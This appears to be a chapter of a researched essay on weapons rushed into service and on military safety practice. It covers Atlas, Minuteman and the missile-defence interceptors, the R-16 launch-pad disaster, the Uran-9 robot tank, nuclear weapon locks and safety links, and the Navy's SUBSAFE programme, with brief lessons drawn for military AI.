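The designs were also better than their early records suggest. According to Johnson, later versions of Atlas, Titan and Thor used as space launchers succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time from the mid-1960s. Engineers could therefore fix most of the early faults, given time.

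Schriever's engineers also learned how to manage a design that kept changing. Some test missiles had failed because contractors or launch crews had altered them in a hurry without recording the changes, so the missiles no longer matched their drawings. In 1959 the Air Force introduced configuration control, based on Boeing's practice with aircraft. A board with members from every affected group had to approve each change, and engineers had to estimate its cost and the delay it would cause. The Air Force could then trace which missiles had which version of a part.

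Minuteman, the first missile programme to use configuration control from early on, finished on time and on budget, and its first ten missiles went on alert during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The new procedures only partly explain this success, because Minuteman also burned solid fuel, which eliminated pumps, leaks and dangerous fuel loading. The procedures were useful enough that Air Force managers took them to NASA for the Moon landings, as Lichtgarn describes in a review of Johnson's later book *The Secret of Apollo*. But configuration control addressed problems that concurrency had made worse, and Boeing already had the basic idea, so it is a weak argument for rushing the first missiles.

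### Ground-based Midcourse Defense

The Pentagon used concurrency again for the system meant to protect the United States from a small number of long-range missiles. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, citing threats from the growing missile programmes of hostile states such as North Korea and Iran. The Pentagon began placing interceptors in silos in Alaska and California in 2004, before it had run realistic operational tests of the system. Each interceptor is a rocket carrying a kill vehicle, a device that finds an incoming warhead in space and rams it.

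The first successful test against a target like an intercontinental missile came in 2017, thirteen years later. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* reports that the director of the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, said the test had replicated a real threat. All 44 planned interceptors were in place by the end of that year, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*.

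It is hard to tell from the test record how well the interceptors would work. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Damning new report chronicles missile defense slip-ups*, the oldest type of kill vehicle, on 20 of the 44 interceptors, had hit its target in two of four tests, the latest in 2008. With so few tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 93 per cent. A newer type, on more than a third of the interceptors, had also succeeded in half its tests. The report that the Federation summarises put the operational realism of the programme's testing at less than 50 per cent.

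Commanders can fire several interceptors at each warhead, and two intercepted a single target in a March 2019 test. If each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting, four give a 94 per cent chance of at least one hit, but 44 interceptors are then enough for only 11 warheads. As with Atlas, this calculation assumes that the kill vehicles fail independently, which is doubtful when they share a design.

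The Missile Defense Agency tried to replace its old kill vehicles with a redesigned one. The project's costs more than tripled, and GAO found that the agency and its contractors had not adequately addressed technical risks despite repeated warnings, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled*. The Pentagon cancelled the project in August 2019. The agency then began work on an entirely new interceptor, due by 2028, and again planned to overlap design and production, according to Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024). GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) warned that the agency was testing the new design with simulations that did not fully represent how the military would use it.

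In March 2026 the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) still counted 44 interceptors. A month later, testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described them as a single layer of defence whose effectiveness was "eroding" as threats advanced. President Trump's Golden Dome programme is meant to add more layers on the ground and in space. The Missile Defense Agency has gone more than twenty years without a replacement for its first interceptors, whereas McNamara could scrap Atlas because Minuteman was ready to replace it.

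### When concurrency pays

A military that fields a weapon early can use it sooner, but it also has to repair the units already fielded and bear any harm a fault does before anyone finds it. Concurrency is worthwhile if the early use is worth more than the repairs and the harm combined, so faults have to be cheap to repair and quick to find. Atlas and Thor were expensive to repair. The interceptors are too, and their faults are slow to emerge because the missiles sit in silos and are rarely tested.

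Correcting each unit takes very little work when the fault is in software, because engineers can write one correction and copy it to every unit. AI saves less work, because a retrained model needs new tests. Configuration control is also needed to record which version each unit has, because a drone crew that doesn't know the version of its target recogniser can't tell whether a known fault affects it.

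Software does not by itself shorten d, because a recogniser's misses can go unnoticed. A software update also cannot undo a strike on the wrong target. Sending more drones may not help either, because a thousand drones with the same recogniser may all miss the same tank.

Concurrency therefore suits a supply-planning tool that staff use every day, if they can see and reverse its mistakes. It is much less suitable for missile-defence software, because a fault may not appear until the first real attack, when there would be no time to send out a correction.

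## Soviet and Russian weapons rushed into service

In 1960 the Soviet Union was hurrying to build a missile force that the United States was already rushing to match. In the middle of that year its only intercontinental missile was the R-7, which could not stay fuelled for long. That autumn Nikita Khrushchev told the United Nations that his country was producing strategic rockets "like sausages from a machine", according to *Challenge to Apollo*, Siddiqi's history of the Soviet space programme. The new R-16 missile was supposed to make that claim true. On 24 October 1960 the first R-16 exploded on its launch pad at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, and killed about a hundred people.

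### A launch for the anniversary

Mikhail Yangel's design bureau gave the R-16 missile propellants that could stay in its tanks, so crews could launch it at short notice. The two liquids were poisonous and corrosive, and caught fire on contact with each other. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, chaired the state commission in charge of the tests, and Yangel was one of his deputies. The missile's customer and its designer therefore led the group that decided whether it was ready to fly.

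The first launch was due in July 1961, and the work was ahead of schedule. Nedelin then decided to launch before 7 November 1960, the 43rd anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010). Its source is the memoirs of Boris Chertok, who worked for Yangel's rival, Sergei Korolev, and so may not have been neutral. But RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, a reconstruction from witnesses' accounts and released documents, also describes the launch as a present for Khrushchev, and says that Yangel was as eager as Nedelin.

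The missile arrived at Baikonur with many unsolved faults. Crews moved it to the pad on 21 October and fuelled it two days later, then found a leak of more than 140 drops a minute. The managers judged the leak acceptable and assigned chemical troops to contain it. They had few other options, because nobody had written a procedure for draining the tanks, and a drained missile would have been too corroded to use again.

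### Repairs with full tanks

Thin membranes kept the R-16's propellants out of the pipes to its engines until small explosive charges burst the membranes. Each membrane worked only once, so nobody could test it beforehand. Yangel did not trust the mechanism, so he had technicians climb into the missile and listen for flowing liquid. They wore no gas masks, which would have muffled the sound. This account comes from Lorenzo von Matterhorn's *The Nedelin Catastrophe*, a post on a rocketry forum that quotes Chertok at length. Chertok thought Yangel and the military made a fundamental error in clearing the missile for flight when they knew the mechanism was unreliable.

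On the evening of 23 October, technicians sent the command to burst membranes in the second stage, but a fault in the control panel burst membranes in the first stage instead. A few minutes later, charges on the valves of a first-stage engine went off by themselves, and a unit that distributed electric current failed. Once its membranes had burst, the missile could stay fuelled for no more than two days.

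Lieutenant Colonel Titov, a department head at the range, recommended draining the missile and sending it back to the factory. Nedelin overruled him and reportedly said, "The nation is waiting for us!" The state commission had the repairs done with the tanks full, and crews worked through the night, according to Siddiqi.

The safety rules required everyone without a task at the pad to leave before fuelling, but about 150 people stayed. The commander of the range and the officer in charge of testing the R-16 did not feel able to enforce the rules against Nedelin, their superior. General Sokolov, the head of a military research institute, suggested that Nedelin move further away. Nedelin called him a coward, and Sokolov left for Moscow, which probably saved his life.

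The Kremlin called at least twice on 24 October to ask when the missile would fly, according to RussianSpaceWeb. After another delay, Nedelin drove to the pad and sat on a chair 15 to 20 metres from the rocket, and his subordinates followed him there. One officer had come only to get Nedelin's signature on papers for a different missile's launch site.

### The switch that lit the engine

The crew was running late and carried out tests and launch preparations at the same time, similar to Schriever's concurrency but within a few hours. The tests involved a sequencer, which switched on the missile's systems in the order needed in flight. Afterwards the crew left the sequencer in its post-launch position, so someone had to reset it to zero.

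By then the crew had switched on the missile's batteries, perhaps because they worried about how these would work in the cold. They had also burst the second stage's membranes, so only one valve kept the propellants out of the engine. As the sequencer turned back to zero, it passed through the step that opened this valve. The second-stage engine lit at 18:45, about half an hour before the planned launch, and its flame burned through the full first-stage tank below.

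The same turn of the switch would have been harmless if the batteries had been off. If the membranes had been intact, the valve would have opened onto an empty pipe. The crew had removed these last protections to save time. Siddiqi notes that the control system also had no circuit to stop a stray command from reaching the second stage.

The fireball was up to 120 metres across. People ran, but the tar under their feet was melting and a fence surrounded the pad. Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette with two colleagues, who apparently hoped to talk him into another delay. Boris Konoplev, who had designed the control system, was among the dead.

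Estimates of the death toll vary widely. An official list from late October 1960 recorded 74 people killed at the pad and 49 injured. Sixteen of the injured later died and searchers found two more bodies, bringing the total to 92. Siddiqi gives Chertok's figure of 126 and mentions estimates as high as 165. In 2024 Russia's emergencies ministry still gave an official toll of 78. The total of 92 has the best support because most of it comes from a list of names, although officials drew up that list within four days of a fire that left many bodies unrecognisable.

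### Rivalry, or an anniversary

The first official Soviet account, in the magazine *Ogonyok* in 1989, blamed the race to catch up with the Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of '60 Launch-Pad Disaster*. The Soviet Union was behind, and Khrushchev's bluff would not work forever. This explains why he wanted the R-16 soon, but not why it had to fly before 7 November, since a single test launch would not have added one working missile to the Soviet force.

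Rivalry with the United States probably made the R-16 urgent, but the anniversary and competition inside the Soviet Union better explain the deadline. Korolev was developing his own new missile, the R-9, and Yangel's side wanted to beat him. Khrushchev had already lost faith in Korolev as the country's best rocket builder and turned to Yangel, who had a reputation to protect. *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) puts the main blame on a system-wide flaw in safety management, which it traces to cultural and political values.

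Nedelin seems to have underestimated the risk, like the states in the worked example that guess too low, rather than taken a calculated gamble. His chair was where he would have been among the first to die in an explosion, and he would hardly have sat there if he had thought one at all likely. The official inquiry also concluded that the managers had been too confident in the missile.

### What the inquiry changed

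Leonid Brezhnev, who later led the Soviet Union, arrived the next morning with a commission of inquiry. He told the staff that the commission would punish nobody, because the guilty had already been punished. The commission blamed a flaw in the control system's design that earlier tests had missed, and found that the crew could have prevented the fire by resetting the sequencer before switching on the batteries. It recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations and better safety measures.

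The members of the inquiry were also in a hurry, and wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and the tests resumed in November. One member, Konstantin Rudnev, headed the state committee that ran the missile industry, and his deputy had died of burns from the fire. The members were knowledgeable, but they were judging a programme that they or their colleagues had helped to run.

The next R-16 flew in early February 1961, and accounts disagree about whether the flight succeeded. Even with the delay, it flew about five months earlier than originally planned. The rush may therefore have saved the programme some time, though many lives were lost. It also delayed other programmes, including Vostok, the spacecraft that would carry the first human into orbit. Nedelin had chaired the Vostok commission too, and several design bureaus worked on both projects, so work on Vostok stopped for more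 than two weeks. The Soviets gave up their plan to launch a person in December 1960.

### A robot tank in Syria

The Uran-9 is a remote-controlled armed vehicle about the size of a small tank. It carries a 30 mm cannon, machine guns and missiles, and is meant to work in teams of three or four while its operators stay out of danger. Its designers said an operator could control it from up to three kilometres away. In 2018 a Russian deputy defence minister confirmed that the military had tested it in Syria (Bendett, 2018, *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*).

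The results were poor. Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at the defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, presented them in April 2018 at a conference in a naval academy in St Petersburg, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*. Bendett lists the faults:

| Part | What went wrong in Syria |
|---|---|
| Control range | 300 to 500 metres among low buildings |
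| Control link | 17 losses of up to a minute and 2 of up to an hour and a half |
| Cannon | Delays and failures in firing, and no firing on the move |
| Sensors | Could identify targets no more than 2 kilometres away, and could not reliably detect enemy sights |
| Running gear | Faults in the rollers and suspension springs |

The short range defeated much of the robot's purpose, because an operator 300 metres behind it is within reach of ordinary rifles. The lost links are hard to judge without knowing how many hours the robot ran. They could add up to more than three hours without control, which would be a disaster in a one-day trial but a smaller problem over several months. The National Interest's *Russia's Uran-9 Unmanned Ground Vehicle Is in Trouble* interprets "loss of control" to mean that the robot stopped working, not that it ran amok. Stopping is the safer failure for an armed robot,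 although it may leave the soldiers beside it without support.

Russia's earlier tests had probably been too easy. In one published video, the Uran-9 drove around an open field with few obstacles to block its radio signal. It fired its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when standing still, so Bendett thinks careful viewers could have foreseen some of the problems. The trial in Syria worked as an operational test should, because it put the machine among buildings and showed that it could not do its job.

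Anisimov concluded that uncrewed vehicles would not be effective in combat for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, he would use them mainly to storm fixed, well-defended positions, alongside other units and with repair crews nearby. Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister, was more hopeful, saying that serial production of ground combat robots "may start already this year". The Uran-9 entered service in January 2019, nine months after Anisimov's talk, according to Wikipedia's *Uran-9*.

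Engineers may have fixed some of the faults in those nine months, though that is not long to redesign a radio link and stabilise a cannon. An industry source claimed that the robot had performed very well in Syria, but also said that work was under way to improve its range, response time and data link. The Russian military has not published a second set of trial results that would show whether any repairs worked.

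Little is known about what the robot has done since. It took part in the large Vostok exercise in 2018 and another exercise in August 2021. United24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, reported that the robot broke down before seeing combat. The outlet has an interest in mocking a Russian weapon, but there seems to be no confirmed report of the Uran-9 fighting in Ukraine, where Russia has relied much more on flying drones, some with AI guidance. Some observers doubt that it fought in Syria either. SOFREP, a military news site, pointed out that nobody outside the Russian military had noticed it there, even though Russia wanted publicity to help sell it abroad.

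Exports and prestige therefore seem to explain the rush better than fear of a rival. Bendett observes that Russian manufacturers, like American ones, sometimes exaggerate what a new weapon can do to create demand for it. No American or Ukrainian robot tank was about to overtake the Uran-9 in 2018, and the military is not known to have faced a deadline when it accepted the robot the following January. Haste did Russia much less harm here than at Baikonur. There are no reports that the robot killed anyone on its own side, and if Russian commanders did keep it away from the front, they limited the harm its faults could do.

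### Secrecy and failure

Soviet secrecy made the R-16 accident worse. According to one account, guards stopped the engineer who was carrying the only draft of the missile's wiring diagram from entering the pad, so the crew had to work without it. Officials refused to tell the hospital doctors treating the first survivors which chemical had poisoned their patients, and relented only after several demands.

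The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and advised the victims' families to say the same. It banned survivors from discussing the fire until 1990. The government kept the secret better from Soviet citizens than from foreigners. According to The Space Review, an American Corona satellite photographed the damaged pad in November 1960. Khrushchev's memoirs, published in the West, also described Nedelin's death. Another missile accident killed people at Baikonur exactly three years after the first fire. The engineers there already knew about the R-16 fire, so it isn't clear that a public report would have helped them.

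The American military also hid faults. The Navy locked the manual for its torpedo exploder in a safe, the Army blamed soldiers for their jammed rifles, and the Air Force refused to show auditors many of its records on the Thor missile. But Congress could hold hearings and publish what it found. American families learned the cause about two years after M16s began jamming, while the families of those killed at Baikonur waited more than 28 years for an official account.

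The Uran-9 is an exception to this contrast. A defence ministry researcher described its failures at a conference, and the international press reported them within about two months, much faster than it had reported the M16's. Russia in 2018 was more open about this weapon than the US Army had been about its rifle, yet the Russian military still accepted the robot. Anisimov's institute could find and report the faults, but it evidently could not delay acceptance until they were fixed.

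Five weapons are too few for a fair comparison, and the sample is biased because it leaves out failures that governments successfully hid. Staff at the Baikonur museum were regularly ordered to destroy records of accidents, according to the space historian James Oberg on Astronautix, a spaceflight reference site. The Soviet cases that historians know about are probably those that were too big to hide or happened to leave documents behind.

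## Resistance to safety devices on nuclear weapons

The United States wants its nuclear weapons always to explode when the president orders it and never to explode otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that helps with "never" often makes "always" less certain. For much of the Cold War, American commanders resisted safety devices that they thought would make their weapons less ready. Much of the evidence comes from engineers at Sandia, the national laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. They knew the weapons well, but they had also invented the devices and wanted the armed services to accept them.

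### Always and never

Most of these devices are switches that stay open, keeping electricity away from the detonators until someone means to use the weapon. Suppose one accident in 1,000 would close such a switch. Two switches in a row cut the risk to one in a million, if they fail independently. But both have to close for the weapon to work in wartime. If each fails to close 1 per cent of the time, the second switch raises the share of duds from 1 to about 2 per cent.

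The earliest bombs largely avoided this conflict. Crews kept a capsule of nuclear material apart from the bomb and inserted it at the last moment, often in the aircraft on the way to the target. Until then, the bomb was incomplete and a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains that this became impractical as fear of a surprise attack grew. From 1957 the United States deployed sealed weapons with the nuclear material already inside, and Strategic Air Command kept fuelled bombers loaded on the ground day and night.

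Here rivalry directly reduced the safety margin. The command expected to have only minutes to respond to a Soviet attack, so it gave up a very good protection. It had also begun keeping older bombs on alert with their capsules in the loading mechanism. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, learned of this only when the warm capsules caused reliability problems.

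Stevens worked on Sandia's first remedy, a switch that closed only when it sensed the motion of a missile in flight. Starting in 1959, Sandia tried to fit such switches to every warhead bound for Europe. Sandia's engineers called the switches "goofproofers", and the Air Force replied that it had no goof-offs. Some of Sandia's own design teams disliked the switches too, because they resented the interference and did not want to tell their military customers that a finished warhead needed a safety fix.

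### Coded locks

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It grew out of a safety switch for demolition charges, which could not rely on a motion sensor because they never fly. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, invented the switch, which closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon.

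In December 1960 members of Congress toured nuclear sites in Europe and returned worried about loose US control of the weapons assigned to allied forces. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who accompanied them, realised that Sandia's switch could serve as a lock, so that an ally could hold a weapon without being able to fire it. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, quotes two purposes for the locks: to stop "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" and "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". President Kennedy halted further deliveries to allies until plans for the locks were under way.

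On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy signed the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those in American hands. The laboratories received an extra $23 million. The first lock kits had reached Air Force missile units in 1961, about seven months after the Atomic Energy Commission authorised earlier funding. Sandia moved that quickly because it had built prototypes before anyone formally asked for them.

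*Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, describes how a team of two opened an early lock. They plugged in a decoder and entered a four-digit code, of which each person knew half. The locks later spread to Air Force missiles and bombs outside Europe. The Navy's ballistic missile submarines were still an exception in 1990, when their crews needed an outside order to launch but not an outside code.

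### Why commanders objected

According to Schlosser, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines all opposed the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness." The services also insisted on changing the locks' original name, "prescribed action link".

An early lock took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes to open, which mattered when a missile could arrive within half an hour. Losing access to the code was a more serious worry. Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer reviewing Schlosser's book, notes that secret American studies all concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. Presidents had prepared for this by giving senior commanders conditional authority to launch. If those commanders did not also have the codes, a lock would prevent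 them from using that authority.

Armed drones raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A drone that needs its operator's approval to fire is safer in normal conditions, but an enemy can stop it from firing by jamming the radio link.

Officers also distrusted the civilians responsible for the locks. Stevens recalls that many believed the Atomic Energy Commission had forced the hardware on them and put their missions at risk, and that some still resented it decades later. They had some reason to complain, because the batteries and chargers for the first locks were unreliable. Sandia sent engineers to Europe to work beside the crews and report their problems to the designers, which reduced some of the hostility.

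### The W47 warhead

The W47, the warhead of the Navy's Polaris submarine missile, showed that a safety device could ruin a weapon. In 1956 the physicist Edward Teller told a Navy study that a light one-megaton warhead was feasible within five years, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*. A nuclear warhead contains ordinary high explosive, which a fire or a bullet might set off at a single point. In a "one-point safe" warhead, such an accident does not cause a nuclear explosion. Livermore's designers had not made the W47 one-point safe when the United States suspended nuclear tests in 1958. They could not do so without testing, so they added a mechanical safety device.

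The safety device corroded in the W47, a warhead the Navy had been sending to sea to deter a Soviet attack. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) report in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* that when Livermore examined a sample of W47s, the device failed to finish arming in many of them. They give no percentage, but say that "a large fraction" of the warheads would have been duds and that the number was rising with age.

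Miller and colleagues were urging Congress not to restrict nuclear testing further, so it suited them to blame the failure on the testing pause of 1958 to 1961. Still, a laboratory is unlikely to invent an embarrassing failure in its own warhead. The case supports the commanders' view that every added part can fail and that a fault in an unfired weapon can go unnoticed for years, but it does not support leaving the protection out. Livermore fixed the W47 by replacing its primary, the first stage of the warhead, with a design that was one-point safe without any mechanical device. Adding safety had made the warhead less reliable because the designers had to do it late, without the tests they needed.

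### Eight zeros

Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons in NATO commands, not the Minuteman missiles in American silos, but Robert McNamara, his secretary of defense, believed he had made sure that Minuteman had locks too. In 2004 Blair told him that every launch crew knew the combination, and McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged".

Blair wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that Strategic Air Command had set the locks on Minuteman missiles to 00000000 so that they could not delay a wartime launch. When he served in the early 1970s, crews had to confirm, as part of the launch checklist, that no digit other than zero had been dialled in. The Air Force denied this in 2014, telling the House Armed Services Committee that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*,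 2014).

Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual says that the eight code wheels on the launch panel "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. To unlock the missiles, the crew turned a switch, and the checklist had no step for entering a code. The March 1978 manual includes that step. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 explains the difference by recording that the command was removing the unlocking code from the control centres and that crews would in future receive it with the launch order.

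These documents establish that before 1977 a crew already had everything it needed to unlock its missiles. They do not quite prove that the eight zeros were the code. The wheels might have sat in a neutral position while the panel supplied another code stored inside it, in which case the Air Force's denial would be literally true. Blair says the missiles would not accept a launch command without the zeros. Only his word supports his claim about Strategic Air Command's motive, and he had founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons. But the Air Force had its reputation to protect, and its reply to Congress left out the 1977 change. Either way, two officers had to turn their keys, but the code would not have stopped a crew that decided to launch without orders.

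Blair had been pressing the Air Force to activate the locks since he left it in 1974, and in 1977 he co-wrote an article on the danger of terrorists seizing a control centre. The official history instead attributes the change to Strategic Air Command's plan to save money by employing fewer crews, who would spend more time on duty and need to sleep there. With one officer asleep, the rule that two people must watch each other no longer gave much protection, so the command needed a lock that worked. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, Minuteman crews still depend on outside codes from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command.

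### Designing for accidents

Locks stop people from misusing a weapon, but they are not meant to protect it in a crash. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs, one of which fell without a parachute and broke apart. Sandia had already designed a change that would have made this type of bomb respond better to such an accident. According to Stevens, the Air Force had not yet installed the kits for this change, and nobody was responsible for checking that units installed safety kits on time. After the crash, the Air Force took all bombs of this type off duty until it had modified them.

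In January 1966 another B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft above Palomares in Spain. The high explosive in two of the B-52's bombs went off and scattered radioactive material. Two years later a B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the fire destroyed all four of its bombs.

Engineers learned from these accidents that they had only been guessing that a short circuit would disable a bomb, and that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit. Burnt insulation can carry current, and a damaged aircraft can easily send 28 volts to a switch, which is enough to close it. A crash can also resemble an attack, because a bomb has no means of detecting whether a crew released it or the aircraft broke apart.

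In 1968 Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, limited the acceptable chance of a premature nuclear explosion in new warheads to one in a million per accident and one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions. Testing couldn't show that a warhead met these limits, since 95 per cent confidence in the accident limit alone would require about three million staged accidents without a failure. Sandia instead looked for a design that would fail predictably, and had one by 1972.

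The safety design puts the parts needed for a nuclear explosion inside an exclusion region, a barrier that keeps out stray energy. Energy can enter only through two strong links, rugged mechanical switches that open a path when they receive the right signal. One needs a coded signal from an operator, and the other responds to the motion of a proper flight to the target. The code is often a pattern of 24 steps, each of which can be one of two kinds. If each step were a coin toss, an accident would produce the right pattern about once in 17 million attempts. Most strong links also jam after a single wrong step.

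No barrier survives every fire, so the design also includes weak links, parts that the weapon needs to explode but that are designed to fail before the strong links do. A common one is the capacitor that stores the detonators' energy and melts in burning jet fuel. In the first version, the capacitor was not always close to the strong links, so a local hot spot could have defeated a strong link before the capacitor failed. Designers reduced such weaknesses in later versions.

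### Retrofitting the older bombs

The new design reached the stockpile in 1977, but thousands of older weapons did not have it. Bob Peurifoy, Sandia's head of weapon development, had read the secret accident reports and concluded that nobody could presume the older bombs were safe. According to Schlosser, Peurifoy argued in February 1974 that Sandia should refit every nuclear weapon carried by aircraft. The first resistance came from Sandia's other senior managers, who said that a refit would suggest the laboratory had been wrong for years, that new weapons would soon replace the old ones, and that research money should not go to bombs already in service.

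In April Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, briefed the general responsible for weapon safety at the Atomic Energy Commission, who did nothing. That autumn Fowler signed a letter listing the weapons that needed refitting or retirement. It urged the military to load nuclear weapons onto aircraft only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". Officials responded mostly with studies. Stevens lists two joint reviews between 1975 and 1977, a new appeal from Sandia in late 1977, and briefings and testimony on an improvement programme in 1980 and 1981.

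The new devices did not always protect a bomb that had them. Ageing F-4 fighters in Europe carried a version of the B61 bomb but could not send the strong link its code in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send that code on the ground, as late as possible, when they entered the code for the lock. The Air Force instead bypassed the strong link during loading, so the aircraft stood on peacetime alert without one of the two main protections.

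The objection about cost had some merit. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a critic of spending at the weapons laboratories, argued that safety upgrades brought far less benefit per dollar than other federal safety programmes. It said that no one was known to have been injured by a nuclear weapon in an accident, except possibly clean-up crews. But 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion are weak evidence that the weapons were safe. That record is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a risk of about 9 per cent per accident, and in some of the crashes the bomb had no nuclear capsule. Even a much smaller risk could justify the expense if the bomb might destroy a city.

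*Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes 1990), a report to Congress by three outside physicists, found that only 52 per cent of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety design. The physicists called the design relatively simple and inexpensive, and saw no technical reason to delay fitting it to the rest. Only 25 per cent of the stockpile had insensitive high explosive, which withstands an impact of about 1,200 miles an hour, whereas the ordinary kind can go off at 100. If the ordinary kind exploded, it could contaminate about 100 square kilometres with plutonium, and the cleanup might cost more than half a billion dollars.

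The panel was especially worried about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. Safety experts had been warning since 1974 that a fire on the runway could scatter its plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert in June 1990, after the concern became public.

### What moved the services

Accidents changed the services' operations faster than their weapons. Strategic Air Command stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert in 1968, the year of the Thule crash, but the SRAM-A missile stayed on ground alert for almost 16 years after the first warnings. Civilian orders took effect faster when they came with money and a device ready to install, as the NATO locks were. Strategic Air Command put working locks on Minuteman missiles when doing so would let the command employ fewer people.

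The panel's full report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), attributed much of the delay to Cold War priorities. The services asked for the most powerful warheads and the longest range, and the improvement programme spent its limited budget on new weapons first. Cold War rivalry therefore contributed to the delay, mainly through competition for money, but it does not explain why managers at Sandia worried about the laboratory's reputation.

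As the rivalry faded, safety also required less sacrifice of military capability. In 1983 the Pentagon had chosen ordinary explosive for the warhead of the Trident II submarine missile. A safer explosive was heavier for the same energy, so using it would have meant accepting a modest loss of explosive power, about 10 per cent less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. Officials considered the safety benefit minor because the missiles were kept at sea or on isolated bases. By 1990 the United States expected arms treaties to reduce the number of warheads on each missile. Drell and colleagues pointed out that the lighter load would let a safer Trident fly further than the existing one.

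When the Cold War ended, the United States retired many old weapons, but it also cancelled the new ones that were supposed to have better safety features. In 1998 its oldest remaining warheads still had no strong links, and engineers were trying to shrink other parts to make room for them. By October 2013 a factory in Kansas City had built its 1,000th strong link for the W76-1, a refurbished Trident warhead, according to Sandia Lab News (2013).

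## Submarine safety and the military case for reliable AI

In 1963, in the middle of the Cold War, the US Navy's submarine force accepted strict new safety rules for its most advanced vessels, while other commanders were resisting safety devices on nuclear weapons. The submarine force has kept the rules since. Its record is the best historical evidence against the argument that rivalry drives safety down.

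### The loss of the Thresher

USS Thresher was the first of a new class of fast, quiet, deep-diving nuclear submarines. On 10 April 1963, it sank during a test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard.

Investigators never established the exact cause. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that the Navy believes a pipe joint failed and let seawater into the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the flooding. In this account, spray short-circuited electrical parts, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew then tried to surface by blowing air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

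About 3,000 of Thresher's brazed pipe joints were exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last shipyard visit, inspectors checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic test, on condition that the checks did not delay the ship. Some 14 per cent were substandard. If the other joints were no better, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 weak ones. The test worked and its results were a clear warning, but the Navy checked only as many joints as the schedule allowed. Sullivan does not explain the reasons for the schedule, so it is unclear from this case whether fear of the Soviets influenced it.

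### How SUBSAFE works

Less than two months after the sinking, the Navy created its Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE. It aims to keep water out of the submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. For each submarine, the Navy lists and maps the structures, systems and components critical to those aims, and SUBSAFE's rules apply only to them. Fire, weapons and the reactor have their own safety programmes. This narrow scope lets the Navy enforce rules that would be very hard to apply to a whole submarine.

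Inside the boundary, the Navy controls material from the purchase contract to installation, so it knows the correct part is in the correct place. Workers record each weld, inspection and pressure test, and sign that they followed the requirements. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence. Without them it will not certify the work, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". When a crew or shipyard opens a certified system for repair, it has to document and test the work again before the system is recertified.

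Three separate offices must agree before a submarine goes to sea. The programme manager answers for cost and schedule. A technical authority sets the standards and decides on exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. Each can stop certification until the others resolve its objection. Navy slides published by the National Academies call this a "separation of powers". The torpedo station at Newport developed, built and tested the Mark 14 without such a check.

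Auditors examine each submarine before its sea trials and inspect the shipyards and offices that do the work. Many of the designers and senior managers then go along on the trials. In the worked example of two rival states, full testing became the better choice once a state's own losses from a failure were large enough. Designers aboard a diving submarine have a similar reason to want full testing, because a failure could kill them.

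### The record and the price

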